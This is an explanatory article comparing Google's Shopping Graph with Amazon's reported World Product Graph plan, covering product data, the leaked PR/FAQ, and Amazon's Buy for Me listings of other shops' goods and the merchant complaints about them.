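# Amazon's World Product Graph and Google's Shopping Graph compared

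## Products, listings and product graphs

A product graph is a database that links each product to its attributes, its sellers and related products. Google has run one, the Shopping Graph, since 2021 and uses it to answer shopping questions in its search pages and AI tools. In November 2026, Reuters reported that Amazon had drafted a plan for another, the World Product Graph, which would cover nearly every product on sale anywhere, including products that Amazon does not sell.

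Google describes its Shopping Graph in blog posts and in long instructions to merchants, while Amazon's plan for a World Product Graph became public only because Reuters saw an internal document. Most of the basic vocabulary therefore comes from Google.

### What a product record contains

A shop that wants its goods to appear on Google supplies a record for each of them. Google's *Product data specification* lists dozens of fields that a record can have. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining product*, an article for the advertising trade site PPC Land, counts seven that every record needs: an identifier, a title, a description, a link to the shop's page, a link to an image, the availability and the price. Availability takes one of four values (in stock, out of stock, preorder or backorder). Clothes need more fields, such as colour and size. Customer reviews are not among the required fields, and Google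 adds them to its database separately from the information the seller supplies about its own goods.

The identifier is usually the shop's own stock number, such as Google's example "A2B4", which other shops don't use. Different shops' listings for the same product may share a Global Trade Item Number (GTIN), the number encoded in the product's barcode. It has 8, 12, 13 or 14 digits, and the last is a check digit that software can recalculate from the others to catch typing errors. Manufacturers get their number ranges from GS1, an international standards organisation, and assign a separate GTIN to each type of item and each way of packing it, so a single filter and a box of two filters have different numbers. Google strongly recommends that sellers give the GTIN but does not require it, because some goods have none. For those, it asks for the manufacturer's part number instead.

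A product, then, is the thing itself, such as one model of vacuum cleaner, however many shops sell it. A listing is one seller's entry for that product, with that seller's price and stock. Google illustrates the idea with a Clinique foundation in the shade "Spice" at Sephora's Fifth Avenue store in New York: that shade at that one store makes one listing. (Google's instructions to merchants use the word "item" for roughly the same thing, which doesn't help.)

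The distinction between products and listings matters most for price, because a product can have several listings with different prices. Southern (2026), in *Google AI Mode Prices Differ From Product Carousel For Same Items*, reported on a comparison between AI Mode, the conversational form of Google Search, and the row of products in Google's ordinary results. The two rarely showed the same products. When they did, they often named different sellers, so a shopper could see two prices for the same item and both could be correct.

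### A vacuum cleaner and its filter

Take an invented vacuum cleaner, the Ostrel 40. Three shops sell it. The replacement filter that fits it is the OF-4, and only Shop C has that. If somebody gathered the shops' records into one plain table, it might look like this:

| Shop | Shop's own ID | Title | GTIN | Price | Stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90071 | Ostrel 40 cordless vacuum cleaner | vacuum cleaner's GTIN | $180 | In stock |
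| B | VC-114 | Ostrel 40, grey | vacuum cleaner's GTIN | $165 | In stock |
| C | OST40G | OSTREL Model 40 stick vac | left blank | $159 | Out of stock |
| C | OSTF4 | Ostrel OF-4 filter | filter's GTIN | $20 | In stock |

The table shows four listings but only two products. The table is enough to answer "What does Shop B charge for the Ostrel 40?" Answering "Who has it cheapest, in stock?" is harder because it requires recognising that the first three rows describe the same machine, and Shop C has left out the number that would confirm this. Deciding whether two records describe the same product is called product matching.

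"Which filter fits?" is harder to answer because no cell in the table holds that information. A search for "Ostrel" and "filter" happens to find the OF-4, but in a bigger table it would also return filters for every other Ostrel model, and it could miss a compatible filter from another manufacturer.

A product graph keeps one entry for each product, attaches the listings to it, and adds a link between the two products:

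```
Shop A  ($180, in stock)      ---+
Shop B  ($165, in stock)      ---+--- sells --->  Ostrel 40 vacuum cleaner
Shop C  ($159, out of stock)  ---+                        ^

|

fits

|
Shop C  ($20, in stock)       ------- sells --->  OF-4 filter
```

The line marked "fits" is a product relationship, which is a stored link between products. Software can use it to answer "Where can I buy a filter for my Ostrel 40 today?" in two steps. It starts at the vacuum cleaner's entry and follows the "fits" link to the OF-4, then reads the OF-4's listings and finds Shop C at $20. Software can also follow the link in reverse to find which machine a loose filter belongs to.

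An ordinary database could answer the question just as well, as long as someone had recorded which part fits which machine in a second table. Computer scientists call the general form of such linked records a knowledge graph, which *AI Agent-Driven Framework for Automated Product Knowledge Graph Construction in E-Commerce* (2025) defines as a representation of entities and their relationships. According to the same paper, building one for products at scale still takes a great deal of manual work.

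### Where the links come from, and what they mean

A link is useful only if its meaning is clear. Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that websites use to label their data for software, has a property called *isAccessoryOrSparePartFor*, which links an accessory or spare part to the product it is for. Schema.org has a separate property for consumables, but a vacuum cleaner filter could arguably go under either.

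Google's basic product record offers almost no way to record such a link. Google tells sellers to leave other products and accessories out of the description. It also forbids the maker of a compatible part to enter the original manufacturer's brand to show that the part fits. If another firm made a cheaper filter for the Ostrel 40, the filter's record would carry that firm's brand and GTIN, and no required field would connect it to the vacuum cleaner.

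Google introduced a way around this in May 2026 by adding optional "conversational attributes" for use in AI Mode and similar tools, including one for related products, according to Search Engine Roundtable, a site that covers search engines. Google's developer documentation divides the related-product entry into three parts: the type of relationship, the type of identifier (a GTIN, for example), and the other product's identifier. Shop C could therefore add the OF-4 to its Ostrel 40 record as a spare part. Shop A could not, because it has no filters and Google's help page *Related product* restricts the field to other products in the seller's own inventory. The seller who knows most about which parts fit may be the manufacturer, or a parts dealer who has never stocked the vacuum cleaner.

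Some links between products record buying habits, not whether the products fit together. Peixoto's *amazon_copurchases* describes a simple product graph of the goods on Amazon's site in 2003, in which a link from one item to another means that customers frequently bought the two together. People who buy an Ostrel 40 may also buy batteries, or a filter for an older machine. Amazon once gave the example of shoppers who buy organic pet food and are also more likely to want a Fitbit, a wearable fitness tracker. Such links are a reasonable basis for recommending products, but they can't be used to tell someone which part to order.

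Amazon's example comes from an article of about 2018 on a product graph that its scientists were then building. A shopper whose aunt has celiac disease wants to know which yogurts are gluten-free, and would ordinarily have to look up each brand and read the label. If the database links each gluten-free yogurt to the concept "gluten-free", a single search finds them all. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a scholarly survey of how to build large databases of facts, describes Amazon's graph as bipartite, meaning that every link connects a product on one side to a property, such as a brand, flavour or ingredient, on the other.

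That arrangement works better for yogurt than for spare parts. The Ostrel 40 and the OF-4 would both link to the brand "Ostrel", but so would every other Ostrel machine and filter. In a strictly bipartite graph, a filter cannot link directly to the machine it fits. Somebody would have to add "fits Ostrel 40" as a property or add a different kind of link.

The older graph was also limited to information relevant to Amazon's own catalogue. Xin Luna Dong, then a principal scientist on the project, told Amazon that it would organise the world's information "as it relates to everything available on Amazon". Any shop's catalogue is limited in this way, since a shop keeps records to sell what it has. Shop A's catalogue contains one of the four listings above, so a customer there can read everything about the vacuum cleaner and still have to go elsewhere to learn that the OF-4 exists. Amazon's customers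 run into the same limit, but less often, because Amazon sells vastly more than Shop A.

### Why an AI model has to look prices up

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learns from a large body of text collected before its training ends, so that text does not include the price Shop B charges for the Ostrel 40 this afternoon. The text may include dozens of older prices for the same machine, from different shops and months, and the model has no reliable way to tell which is still current. If it is asked for a price and can't look it up, it can produce a plausible number that may be wrong.

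So many listings change that frequent retraining is a poor substitute for looking up current information. Rijo cites Google's May 2026 figure of more than 2 billion listings updated every hour. Google's records also allow for the same product having different prices and stock in different branches of a chain.

A system that answers well therefore works in stages. Suppose someone asks for a cordless vacuum cleaner under $170 that is available now. The model turns the request into a query that specifies the product type, price limit and stock status. The database returns the matching records, which in the invented example means Shop B's listing at $165 (Shop C's is cheaper but out of stock). The model then writes its answer from those records. If Shop B sold its last one an hour ago and nobody updated the record, the answer will be wrong however good the model is.

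Facts about fit, by contrast, hardly change, so a model could in principle have learned from its training text that the OF-4 fits the Ostrel 40. But far less is written about obscure spare parts than about common products, and a part number that is almost right is useless to the buyer. A stored link is the safer source, provided it was entered correctly.

### Assistants, agents and the product-data layer

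A shopping assistant is an AI system that recommends products and answers questions about them. A shopping agent also acts for the shopper, for example by filling a cart or paying. Amazon's shopping assistant is Alexa for Shopping, which combines its earlier assistant, Rufus, with Alexa+, the newer version of its voice assistant.

Some products are partly assistants and partly agents. AI Mode began as a way to ask questions, but Osmundson (2026), in *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada*, reports that Google is extending direct checkout in AI Mode and its Gemini app to Canadian shoppers. A tool that takes part in the purchase has moved some way towards being an agent, even if the shopper still chooses the goods and approves the payment. This shift raises the stakes, because a shopper has a chance to notice that an assistant has recommended the wrong filter before buying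 it, while an agent with permission to pay may already have ordered it.

The product-data layer is the store of product facts that assistants and agents consult. It is separate from the AI model, which interprets the request and writes the reply, and from the shop, which stocks and ships the goods. One company may own all three or only one. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Heiko Hotz pitches 60 billion listings as fuel for shopping agents* that Google's AI Mode and Gemini draw on the same store as its shopping advertisements and free listings. The layer can also serve software that its owner did not build. Rijo reports that Google is offering its catalogue to developers of AI agents.

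### The two systems

Google presented the Shopping Graph at its developer conference, Google I/O, in 2021. Google's *Working with merchants to give you more ways to shop* described it as a constantly changing model of products, sellers, brands, reviews and stock, and of how these relate to one another. Google has since likened it to its Knowledge Graph, the company's database of facts about people, places and things. The comparison fits the structure better than the contents, because a listing can go out of date within the hour, while a fact about a person or a place may stay true for decades. Google also describes listings and attributes far more than links such as "this filter fits that vacuum cleaner", so it is hard to tell from its descriptions how many such links the Shopping Graph holds.

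As far as anyone outside Amazon can tell, the World Product Graph is a plan. Reuters described it on 13 November 2026 in a story that The Jerusalem Post ran as *Amazon plans to own international product data, battle AI shopping agents*. The story drew on an internal document in which product relationships are near the centre of the case for building the graph. According to the document, Amazon cannot be the place for every shopping trip while its customers have to turn to Google, manufacturers' sites or reviewers to find out how one product relates to another. Shop A's customer with an Ostrel 40 and a clogged filter is in that position. Amazon told Reuters that draft, outdated documents often give an incomplete picture, and that this one did not necessarily reflect its current plans.

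## What is known about Amazon's plan

Nearly everything public about the World Product Graph comes from the Reuters story that The Jerusalem Post ran on 13 November 2026. Reuters reviewed the internal document and cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Everyone else depends on the few sentences Reuters quoted and its summary of the rest.

As of early December 2026, no later outlet seems to have found a second document or a new witness, and Amazon seems to have added nothing to its first statement. Retelling has mostly made the story sound more certain. For example, InternetUA's *Таємний план Amazon* ("Amazon's secret plan", 2026) took it from another Ukrainian site, which had taken it from Reuters. Reuters cited one person for the news that Amazon was moving staff onto the project, but InternetUA cites "sources".

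### Inside the document

According to the document, Amazon aims to let shoppers do all their research on its site, instead of leaving to do "painstaking research" on tech forums and elsewhere. Amazon would get some of the data for the World Product Graph from brands and retailers, and collect the rest by crawling other retailers' websites.

According to the document, Coca-Cola and Bayer are among the companies that have already signed up to contribute product data, and Amazon held a "CEO-level" summit for a trial with Procter & Gamble. The companies did not reply when Reuters asked for comment.

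These are slightly odd brands for a plan justified by the relationships between products. Shoppers can choose a bottle of Coke without knowing how it relates to other products. Procter & Gamble is a better test, because its Gillette cartridges and Oral-B electric toothbrush heads fit only some handles. But none of the three companies makes vacuum cleaners, printers or cars, where a stored link between a machine and its parts would help shoppers most.

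The project belongs to Amazon's Selection & Catalog Systems unit, under vice president Robert Tekiela, who did not respond to Reuters. *Powering online shopping for global customers*, an undated Amazon recruitment page, describes the unit's mission as growing the range of products and improving product data. So the people who run the catalogue are responsible for the plan, rather than the teams that build Amazon's search or its shopping assistant.

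Tekiela has led that work since at least 2023, when he was already the unit's vice president and Amazon introduced AI tools that turn a seller's few words into a full listing. He explained then that the models could infer missing details, such as that a table is round if its specifications list a diameter. A database of goods that Amazon has never handled would presumably need a lot of such inference.

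### What the unnamed people added

One of the people told Reuters that Amazon was shuffling staff to get the project started. This is stronger evidence than most of the document because it concerns what Amazon is doing rather than what it would like to do. But it comes from one unnamed person, and the shuffle could involve a handful of engineers or a whole department. The people also said that Amazon could change or abandon the project for financial or other reasons.

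Reuters could not determine whether Amazon will carry out the plan, or when. The document's release date is 1 October 2027. Reuters called that date aspirational and could not establish whether Amazon could realistically make the plan public by then. The date could refer to announcing the database or to having a working one. Reuters also could not find out how Amazon meant to crawl other companies' sites, or whether it would need their permission in every case.

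Reuters wrote, as its own analysis, that the plan could cut into Google's dominance in online search, hold off Walmart and answer the rise of AI agents. In the passages about research that Reuters quoted, the document's case starts from the observation that shoppers leave Amazon to look things up, including on Google. The document may well discuss rival agents too, but outsiders can't check how large a part they play in it. Amazon is worried about such agents in any case. According to InternetUA, it blocked Meta's assistant Muse and Elon Musk's agent Grok from its site in September 2026.

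### How to read a PR/FAQ

The document is a PR/FAQ ("press release and frequently asked questions"), which Amazon's staff write before they decide to build a product. It starts with a mock press release that announces the product as if it were finished, followed by answers to questions that customers might ask. Reuters describes the typical PR/FAQ as a six-page memo that makes the business case for a new product or service.

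The method dates back to at least 2006, when Werner Vogels, Amazon's chief technology officer, explained it in *Working Backwards*, a post on the blog All Things Distributed. A team first writes the documents it will need at launch, then works towards documents closer to the engineering. Starting with the customer is supposed to lead the team to the smallest set of technical requirements needed.

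Many PR/FAQs never lead to a product. Amazon tells potential recruits that employees at any level can start a big idea by writing one, and that colleagues keep re-evaluating the idea as the document circulates. In a book extract on Amazon's website, former executives Colin Bryar and Bill Carr call the process a systematic way to vet ideas. Dropping an idea after six pages costs far less than dropping it after two years of engineering, so a company that uses the method properly should expect to discard many of them.

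The format also affects how far each detail in the Reuters story can be relied on. A mock press release needs a date, so 1 October 2027 may be only a placeholder. The document is written as if on launch day, so it treats the problem as already over, saying of the answers shoppers want that "the only way to find them has been to leave Amazon".

It is harder to tell whether the brands named as partners have really joined. Reuters, which had the document, reported that Coca-Cola and Bayer had already signed up. But it is unclear whether that statement comes from the mock press release, which might name partners Amazon only hopes to have, or from the more factual material behind it. Neither company has confirmed that it signed up. The Procter & Gamble summit seems more likely to have taken place.

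However, if the project did involve a vice president, staff changes and a meeting at chief-executive level, it was probably more than one employee's idea, and senior people were taking it seriously. They may still have been deciding whether to build it.

### Amazon's reply

Amazon's statement to Reuters does little to settle the matter. The company called the paper a "brainstorming document" and said that draft, outdated documents often give an incomplete picture. It added that it was constantly working on ideas to make its catalogue "comprehensive, accurate, and helpful for customers", which fairly summarises the purpose of the World Product Graph.

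The statement did not dispute that the document was genuine or say that Amazon had dropped the project. It called the document "outdated", so there may be a later draft with a different size or name. The document described frequent inaccuracies in Amazon's shopping assistant, but Amazon responded that the assistant's accuracy had reached 97%, according to InternetUA. If so, the document may be out of date on at least that point.

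Amazon's job advertisements give some evidence that does not depend on the leak. Amazon's *Principal Product Manager* (2026), posted on 14 April for a job in New York, sought a leader to work solely on a "Catalog Product Graph initiative". The new manager would decide how Amazon records links between products, such as compatible accessories, different pack sizes and successive generations. One task was "capturing how brands organize and merchandize their products". According to the leaked document, the World Product Graph relies on "discovering how brands organize their products", which Amazon would learn from the brands' websites.

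The two phrases are similar enough to suggest that the projects are related, but this is an inference. The advertisement doesn't mention the World Product Graph or goods that Amazon doesn't sell. The Catalog Product Graph could be a first stage of the larger plan, or a separate, more modest project from which some language was reused in the document.

The same advertisement says the work will support "next-generation agentic shopping experiences". A second one from spring 2026, Amazon's *Principal Product Manager* for a job in Seattle, starts from the premise that the future of shopping is agentic. Its stated goal is to make the catalogue "the definitive source of product and brand knowledge" for AI shopping. The advertisements therefore support Reuters' interpretation that Amazon's product data is linked to AI shopping, but neither makes clear whether other companies' agents would ever have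 access to the data.

### What is not public

No figure for the planned size of the World Product Graph is public. Reuters' phrase "virtually every item" leaves unclear whether Amazon would count products or listings, and the two counts can differ several-fold. The budget is not public either, though the people who spoke to Reuters evidently thought the project could fail because of money.

The technical design is unknown, including whether Amazon would build a new database or extend its existing catalogue. The word "World" suggests that the plan covers many countries, but no list of them is public. The choice of countries would greatly affect the work, because the same product can have a different name, plug or pack size in different countries.

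It is also unknown whether outsiders could use the data. If the World Product Graph were available only to Alexa for Shopping, it would be a way to improve Amazon's own shop. If Amazon opened it to other companies' shopping agents, it would compete much more directly with the catalogue Google is offering developers.

### From Amazon's goods to everyone's

*Challenges and Innovations in Building a Product Knowledge Graph* (Dong, 2017), a set of slides from Amazon's early work on its product graph, gave the mission as "To answer any question about products and related knowledge in the world". The work itself was narrower. Amazon explained about a year later that the team gathered information from the internet at large as well as from Amazon's product pages, but used it to describe things that Amazon sold. For example, the team might link a meat thermometer to the idea of a summer barbecue,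 so that a search for one would bring up the other.

Amazon Science's *Building product graphs automatically* describes a later system, AutoKnow, which expanded the graph with much less manual work. It used Amazon's existing product categories, its catalogue and logs of what users did on the site. AutoKnow increased the number of facts about groceries, beauty, baby and health products by almost 200%, but the graph still covered only products in Amazon's catalogue.

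Selection Monitoring, another team in the catalogue unit, writes software that finds products not yet on Amazon and adds them to the catalogue, according to Amazon's undated job advertisement *Principal Product Manager Tech, Selection Monitoring*. The team evaluates millions of products a day and picks out the ones most worth adding. It has existed since at least 2022, when one of the scientists on Amazon's recruitment page joined it.

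By 2025 Amazon was also showing shoppers goods from other companies' websites. *Principal Product Manager* (2025), an Amazon job advertisement from May, was for someone to lead "Off-Amazon Selection on Amazon" for the company's search team. Project Starfish, which became publicly known in 2025, seems to have been part of the same effort. PPC Land's *Amazon AI scraping project creates unauthorized listings for small brands* describes it as a programme in which AI agents search independent shops' websites for products that Amazon lacks and write listings for them in Amazon's app. Shoppers can buy some of these products through Amazon with a feature called "Buy for Me"; for others, the app sends them to the seller's site.

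Affected sellers and industry observers have linked Starfish to those listings, but PPC Land's account includes no confirmation from Amazon. The listings themselves are better documented. In November 2025 Amazon said Buy for Me had more than 500,000 products, up from 65,000 at launch. The next month, small sellers began to complain on Instagram and LinkedIn that Amazon had listed their goods without asking. Two of them, Bobo Design Studio and Hitchcock Paper, said they had never opted in. According to PPC Land, the retailers found old prices and products that were no longer in stock. Orders came from anonymous email addresses, so shops could not easily contact customers about returns.

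The AI listing tools of 2023 needed a seller to type a few words and review the result. With Starfish, according to PPC Land, Amazon's software found the product and wrote the listing without the seller's involvement, and the seller might learn of it only when an order came in.

The World Product Graph would go further than Amazon's earlier projects in two ways. First, it would combine the detailed information of the earlier product graph, which described Amazon's own goods, with the wider range of Starfish, which turned other shops' goods into sales listings. It would also link products that Amazon sells to products that it doesn't. Second, it would give Amazon a reason to keep records of products it makes no money from. An entry for the Ostrel 40's filter would be useful to Amazon even if it could neither stock the filter nor pass an order to Shop C, because the customer would have looked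 it up on Amazon instead of Google.

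## Where each company gets its product data

Google collects product data for the Shopping Graph both by accepting submissions and by using software to read product web pages. Amazon relies on sellers and brands for data about the goods in its own store, but since 2025 it has also copied product data from other shops' websites.

Google's instructions are much clearer about what a seller must do than about what Google does with the data afterwards. Amazon's existing programmes are covered by company announcements and by complaints from shop owners who found their goods on Amazon. The complaints are often more useful. The Reuters story is the only account of the World Product Graph's additional sources.

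### One record's way through Merchant Center

Suppose Shop B wants its Ostrel 40 to appear on Google at $165. It opens an account in Merchant Center, Google's free tool for sellers, and sends a feed, which is a file or data stream with a record for each item. A small shop might upload a spreadsheet, or leave a file on its website for Google to collect on a schedule. A larger one can connect its stock system through the Merchant API, so that its software updates Google as soon as the price changes. Google's *Merchant Center announcements change log* describes the API as the future main tool for managing product data.

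The shop therefore largely controls how often its data arrives. If Google collects Shop B's file every morning and the shop cuts its price at noon, the feed will show the old price until the next morning. Records expire after 30 days unless the shop sends them again, which removes abandoned listings.

Google first checks that the record has the required fields, including a price with a currency and a link to a usable image. The GTIN's check digit exposes most typing errors, but not a valid GTIN on the wrong product. If an employee at Shop B pastes the filter's GTIN into the vacuum cleaner's record, the check digit is still correct, and Google may record the vacuum cleaner's price as a price for the filter.

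Google also compares the record with the seller's page. Its crawler, the software that reads web pages, follows the link in the record and checks that the price and stock match. If the page now shows $175, Google may update its copy to match or reject the listing until the shop fixes the difference. The change log describes a strict version of this check for vehicle advertisements, in which Google compares the submitted data with the website for every vehicle and disapproves those that don't match.

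The comparison can only catch differences between the feed and the page. If Shop B's stock system wrongly counts an extra vacuum cleaner on the shelf, both will show it as in stock, and Google can't check the shelf. Records that lack optional information, such as which machine the OF-4 fits, can also get through.

Other rules apply to the products and shops themselves. Google began restricting advertisements for pill presses in September 2025, so even a flawless product record would not help someone selling one. Its misrepresentation rules also cover shops that fail to deliver or whose refund process doesn't work.

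A record that passes Google's checks becomes eligible to appear, but Google can check the page again later, and it changes the required data every year. In April 2026 it added a field for the latest time a customer can order and have the shop start processing the order that day. Shops in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area that offer in-store collection also had to supply pickup costs from the end of September.

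Sellers put up with this because they get free listings and can use the same data for paid advertisements. According to Google's *Sources of shopping info*, the information may also appear on YouTube. Google has announced a report that will show brands how shoppers discover their products in AI Mode and Gemini. This may help brands decide which missing details to add.

Google gets some of its information through Amazon, whose warehouses ship orders for other shops' websites. In about October 2024, Google announced an integration that would let those shops show more accurate delivery times on Google. The shops sign up through a form in Amazon's seller dashboard.

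### Manufacturers, web pages and reviews

Shop B knows what it charges for the Ostrel 40 but may describe the machine badly. Manufacturer Center, a separate Google tool, lets the brand supply the product's name, description, features and pictures, no matter which shop sells it. The GTIN connects this information to the shops' listings. Shop C left out the GTIN, so the manufacturer's description may never reach its listing.

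A manufacturer doesn't need to update its product data as often as a shop updates its prices, since a vacuum cleaner's dimensions don't change daily. That makes it easier to forget the update when something does change. If Ostrel fits a new battery but leaves the old running time in its record, every shop's listing could repeat the mistake.

Google's page on its sources names only data that brands, retailers and other content providers send in. It doesn't mention crawling, but Google also publishes instructions for labelling product pages so that its crawler can read them. These labels, or markup, sit in the page's code, where shoppers don't see them. For Shop B, the important part might look like this:

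```
"name": "Ostrel 40, grey",
"offers": {
   "price": "165.00",
   "priceCurrency": "USD",
   "availability": "InStock"
}
```

Without the markup, software has to work out which number on the page is the current price, rather than the old price, the monthly instalment or the price of another product in the margin. The markup lets software read the price directly, but it can be wrong. For example, a shop might show customers a sale price while its page template still gives the old price in the code. Google can report an error if a required label is missing, but a plausible wrong value is harder to spot.

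Crawling can reach shops that never send a feed, and Merchant Center can also create a small shop's records from its website. Data collected this way is only as current as the crawler's last visit. A shop can put instructions in a file called robots.txt to keep crawlers out. Google's main crawler follows them, but they are advisory, as Digiday explains, and another company's crawler can ignore them.

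Google gets reviews from shops and from companies that collect reviews on the shops' behalf. A review changes less often than a price, but it has to be attached to the right product. Even accurate praise for the Ostrel 30 would mislead shoppers on the Ostrel 40's page. Whoever collected the review is mostly responsible for checking that the reviewer bought the product, because Google may have no record of the sale.

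### What sellers and brands give Amazon

Amazon's ordinary catalogue also starts with data from sellers and brands. A seller who offers something already in the catalogue normally adds a price and stock level to the existing product page. For a new product, the seller supplies the title, description, pictures and other details. Amazon's software then checks the entry and may fill gaps. A brand that registers with Amazon gets more control over its product descriptions.

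Amazon has a big advantage with prices in its own store, because the listed price is the one it will charge at checkout. Google's record of Shop B's price is a copy of information on Shop B's website, and the copy can be wrong. Amazon also knows the stock in its own warehouses, although it relies on sellers to report the stock they keep themselves.

Sellers can update these prices automatically. *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin* (Westmoreland, 2026) describes software that monitors a seller's business around the clock and can adjust prices or restock goods within limits the seller sets. These automatic updates don't help if the seller has entered the wrong voltage or attached an offer to the wrong product page.

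In September 2026, Amazon announced that it will let sellers manage their Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales from their Amazon dashboards (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon will let sellers manage Walmart, eBay, Shopify and TikTok sales*). Morton (2026), in *Amazon Opens Seller Central To eBay, Shopify, TikTok & Walmart*, points out that this also gives Amazon more data from beyond its own platform. In this case, sellers choose to connect their accounts.

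### The two planned additions

Brands and retailers would contribute to the World Product Graph continuously, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. That suggests something like a feed, but there is no public information about which fields they would send, how often they would send them, who would check them or what the contributors would get in return.

Crawling, the other planned source, could supply information that feeds tend to lack. For example, Ostrel's own website may list the OF-4 filter among the parts for the Ostrel 40. A crawler could learn from that page that the filter fits, even if no shop has ever put this in a feed. Since compatibility rarely changes, a monthly visit might be enough. Prices would need much more frequent updates, so Amazon would have good reason to want both feeds and crawling.

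It is still unclear whether Amazon would always ask permission, and many shops already have rules against crawling. Shopify, whose software runs many small online shops, has added a default policy to its merchants' sites to discourage unauthorised scraping. Amazon blocks other companies' crawlers from its own store.

### Buy for Me as a test case

Amazon has tried listing other shops' goods without asking them first. Buy for Me is part of Shop Direct, a programme that began in February 2025 and also includes products that shoppers can buy only on the seller's own site.

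As Amazon described Buy for Me when testing began, the shopper taps another shop's product and sees a page in Amazon's app similar to those for products Amazon sells. After the shopper confirms the address, shipping cost and payment method, an AI agent goes to the other shop's website and fills in the checkout form. The agent uses Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude. The other shop ships the goods and handles any returns.

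Amazon takes the descriptions, pictures, prices and ratings in its Buy For Me listings from merchants' sites, refreshes them "regularly" and may modify them for display, according to an Amazon help page quoted in Modern Retail's *Brands are upset that ‘Buy For Me’ is featuring their products* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s AI agents spark backlash from retailers after listing their products* (2026) reports that Amazon also uses AI to check the price, the description and whether the product is in stock.

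Sellers suspected that Project Starfish supplied the listings. Amazon confirmed to Business Insider that Starfish supports Buy for Me, according to Fox News. Fox News also reports that Starfish was to collect data from 200,000 brand websites and map it to Amazon's catalogue. It was unclear whether Amazonbot, Amazon's web crawler, collected the data.

By early January 2026, shoppers could buy more than 500,000 products this way, and the checks were clearly missing some errors. Angie Chua, the founder of Bobo Design Studio, a stationery brand in California, received orders for goods that she had removed from her shop. One of her vinyl stickers appeared on Amazon with a photograph of a pair of pants, which she has never sold. Amazon says it doesn't generate AI images of brands' products, so the source of the photograph is unknown. Hitchcock Paper, in Virginia, got dozens of orders for a stress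 ball that it didn't sell.

Sammy Gorin, an artist in New York, sells paper goods to shops at wholesale prices in a password-protected section of her website. Her wholesale customers have to supply certificates so that she can exempt their orders from sales tax. Yet Gorin bought one of the wholesale products through Buy for Me as an ordinary shopper. Amazon may have copied the price correctly, but it was meant only for wholesale customers, so checking the record against the page again would not have caught the problem.

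Chua was not an isolated case, but it is hard to say how common such errors were. When Modern Retail reported on her survey, the survey had drawn 145 responses from brands that believed Amazon had listed their products without consent. SiliconANGLE reported that more than 180 small businesses contacted her. Many had heard about the problem from her Instagram video, so they are not a random sample, and their complaints can't be used to estimate what share of the listings was wrong.

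Even accurate listings would have been unwelcome to some of the owners. Amanda Stewart, who founded the children's clothing shop Mochi Kids, had stayed off Amazon, partly because of counterfeits and resellers, but she found her catalogue of 4,000 products there. One of the brands she stocks forbids its retailers to sell on Amazon, so she had to explain that she hadn't listed its goods herself.

Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business, noticed the odd orders around Christmas and told Bloomberg that she hadn't worried about them at first because "We were getting customers." Bloomberg Law's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that people then began to complain.

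Amazon replied that the programmes were tests that helped customers find products and brought businesses additional sales. It said any business could opt out by email and that it would remove the listings promptly. PPC Land reported that sellers could not opt out, but Chua opted out and Amazon took her listings down within days. She said some incomplete pages remained, with jumbled titles made from keywords in her original listings.

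An opt-out is little use to a shop that doesn't know it is in the programme. Stewart and Emi Moon, owner of the art brand Peachie Kei, searched for their products on Amazon only after seeing Chua's video. Moon wanted Amazon to ask shops before including them. Juozas Kaziukėnas, an independent e-commerce analyst, called the approach "very unlike Amazon", which normally requires brands to apply, accept an invitation or set up their own listings.

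Other companies had already had trouble with software that shops on retailers' websites. The Information reported in January 2026 that many sites blocked this software, and that when it did get through, it struggled to shop accurately. OpenAI was instead arranging for retailers' systems to send product and order data to ChatGPT. Amazon was still sending its software to the websites, but it soon began to ask for data feeds as well.

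### From copied pages to feeds

In March 2026 Amazon opened Shop Direct to feeds from Feedonomics, Salsify and CEDCommerce, three companies that already send merchants' catalogues to other platforms. A feed can update products, prices and stock in real time. Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2026) notes that the feed format is similar to Google Shopping's, so a merchant with a Google feed can reuse most of the work.

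Amanda Doerr, the Amazon vice president in charge of the programme, told Modern Retail that feeds were an easy way to get complete data from merchants, and that without them Amazon had to gather the data from the public internet. Feeds should prevent some of the mistakes described in the January complaints, since a merchant can leave out its wholesale prices and mark a product as unavailable as soon as it sells out. EMARKETER's *Amazon makes it easier for brands to drive sales without selling* also describes feeds as a possible way to rebuild trust.

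Amazon said that by then Shop Direct had over 100 million products from more than 400,000 merchants, and that "tens of millions" of these were available through Buy for Me, up from 500,000 in January. Neither Buy for Me figure includes products that shoppers could buy only on the merchant's own site.

Amazon gave these figures in the same announcement that opened the programme to the new feeds, so most of the 100 million products must have arrived some other way. The public web seems the most likely source, given what Doerr said. If so, Amazon was already crawling other shops on a very large scale months before Reuters reported Amazon's plan to crawl them for the World Product Graph. But Amazon hasn't published a breakdown, and some merchants may have had earlier arrangements to send data.

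EMARKETER expected a self-service portal for merchants in March. *Amazon Shop Direct* (Schock, 2026) reported its launch in early November. A merchant confirms its website, sends a catalogue through a feed company or directly to Amazon, and can then see which products are visible to shoppers. The programme covers only customers in the United States.

According to Schock, Amazon also said in November that tens of millions of customers had discovered hundreds of millions of products from other shops since the programme began. That figure covers more than a year, and some of the products may no longer be listed. In *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping*, Thompson (2026) treats the figure as the number of products visible now.

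Thompson also reports that merchants who join give Amazon a worldwide, royalty-free licence to use and adapt their catalogue data. No other outlet seems to have confirmed this. Such a licence could be useful for the World Product Graph, but would cover only merchants who accepted the terms.

The dispute over consent is only partly settled. Merchants now have a better way to correct their listings, and Amazon says they receive the name and address of each Buy for Me customer. But in its March announcement, Amazon still told merchants how to opt out, and it doesn't appear to have promised to ask before including a shop.

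The benefit to merchants is also uncertain. Amazon charges them no commission and says it has referred customers to their sites millions of times. Kaziukėnas thinks the feeds clearly improve Amazon's data, but finds their benefit to merchants less clear. Shops make a similar trade with Google, but they have had years to find out what a Google listing is worth to them.

### What each company can see

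Both companies also learn from what people do on their sites. This data arrives constantly, and no seller has to enter it, but it is easy to misread because shoppers click on what a site puts in front of them.

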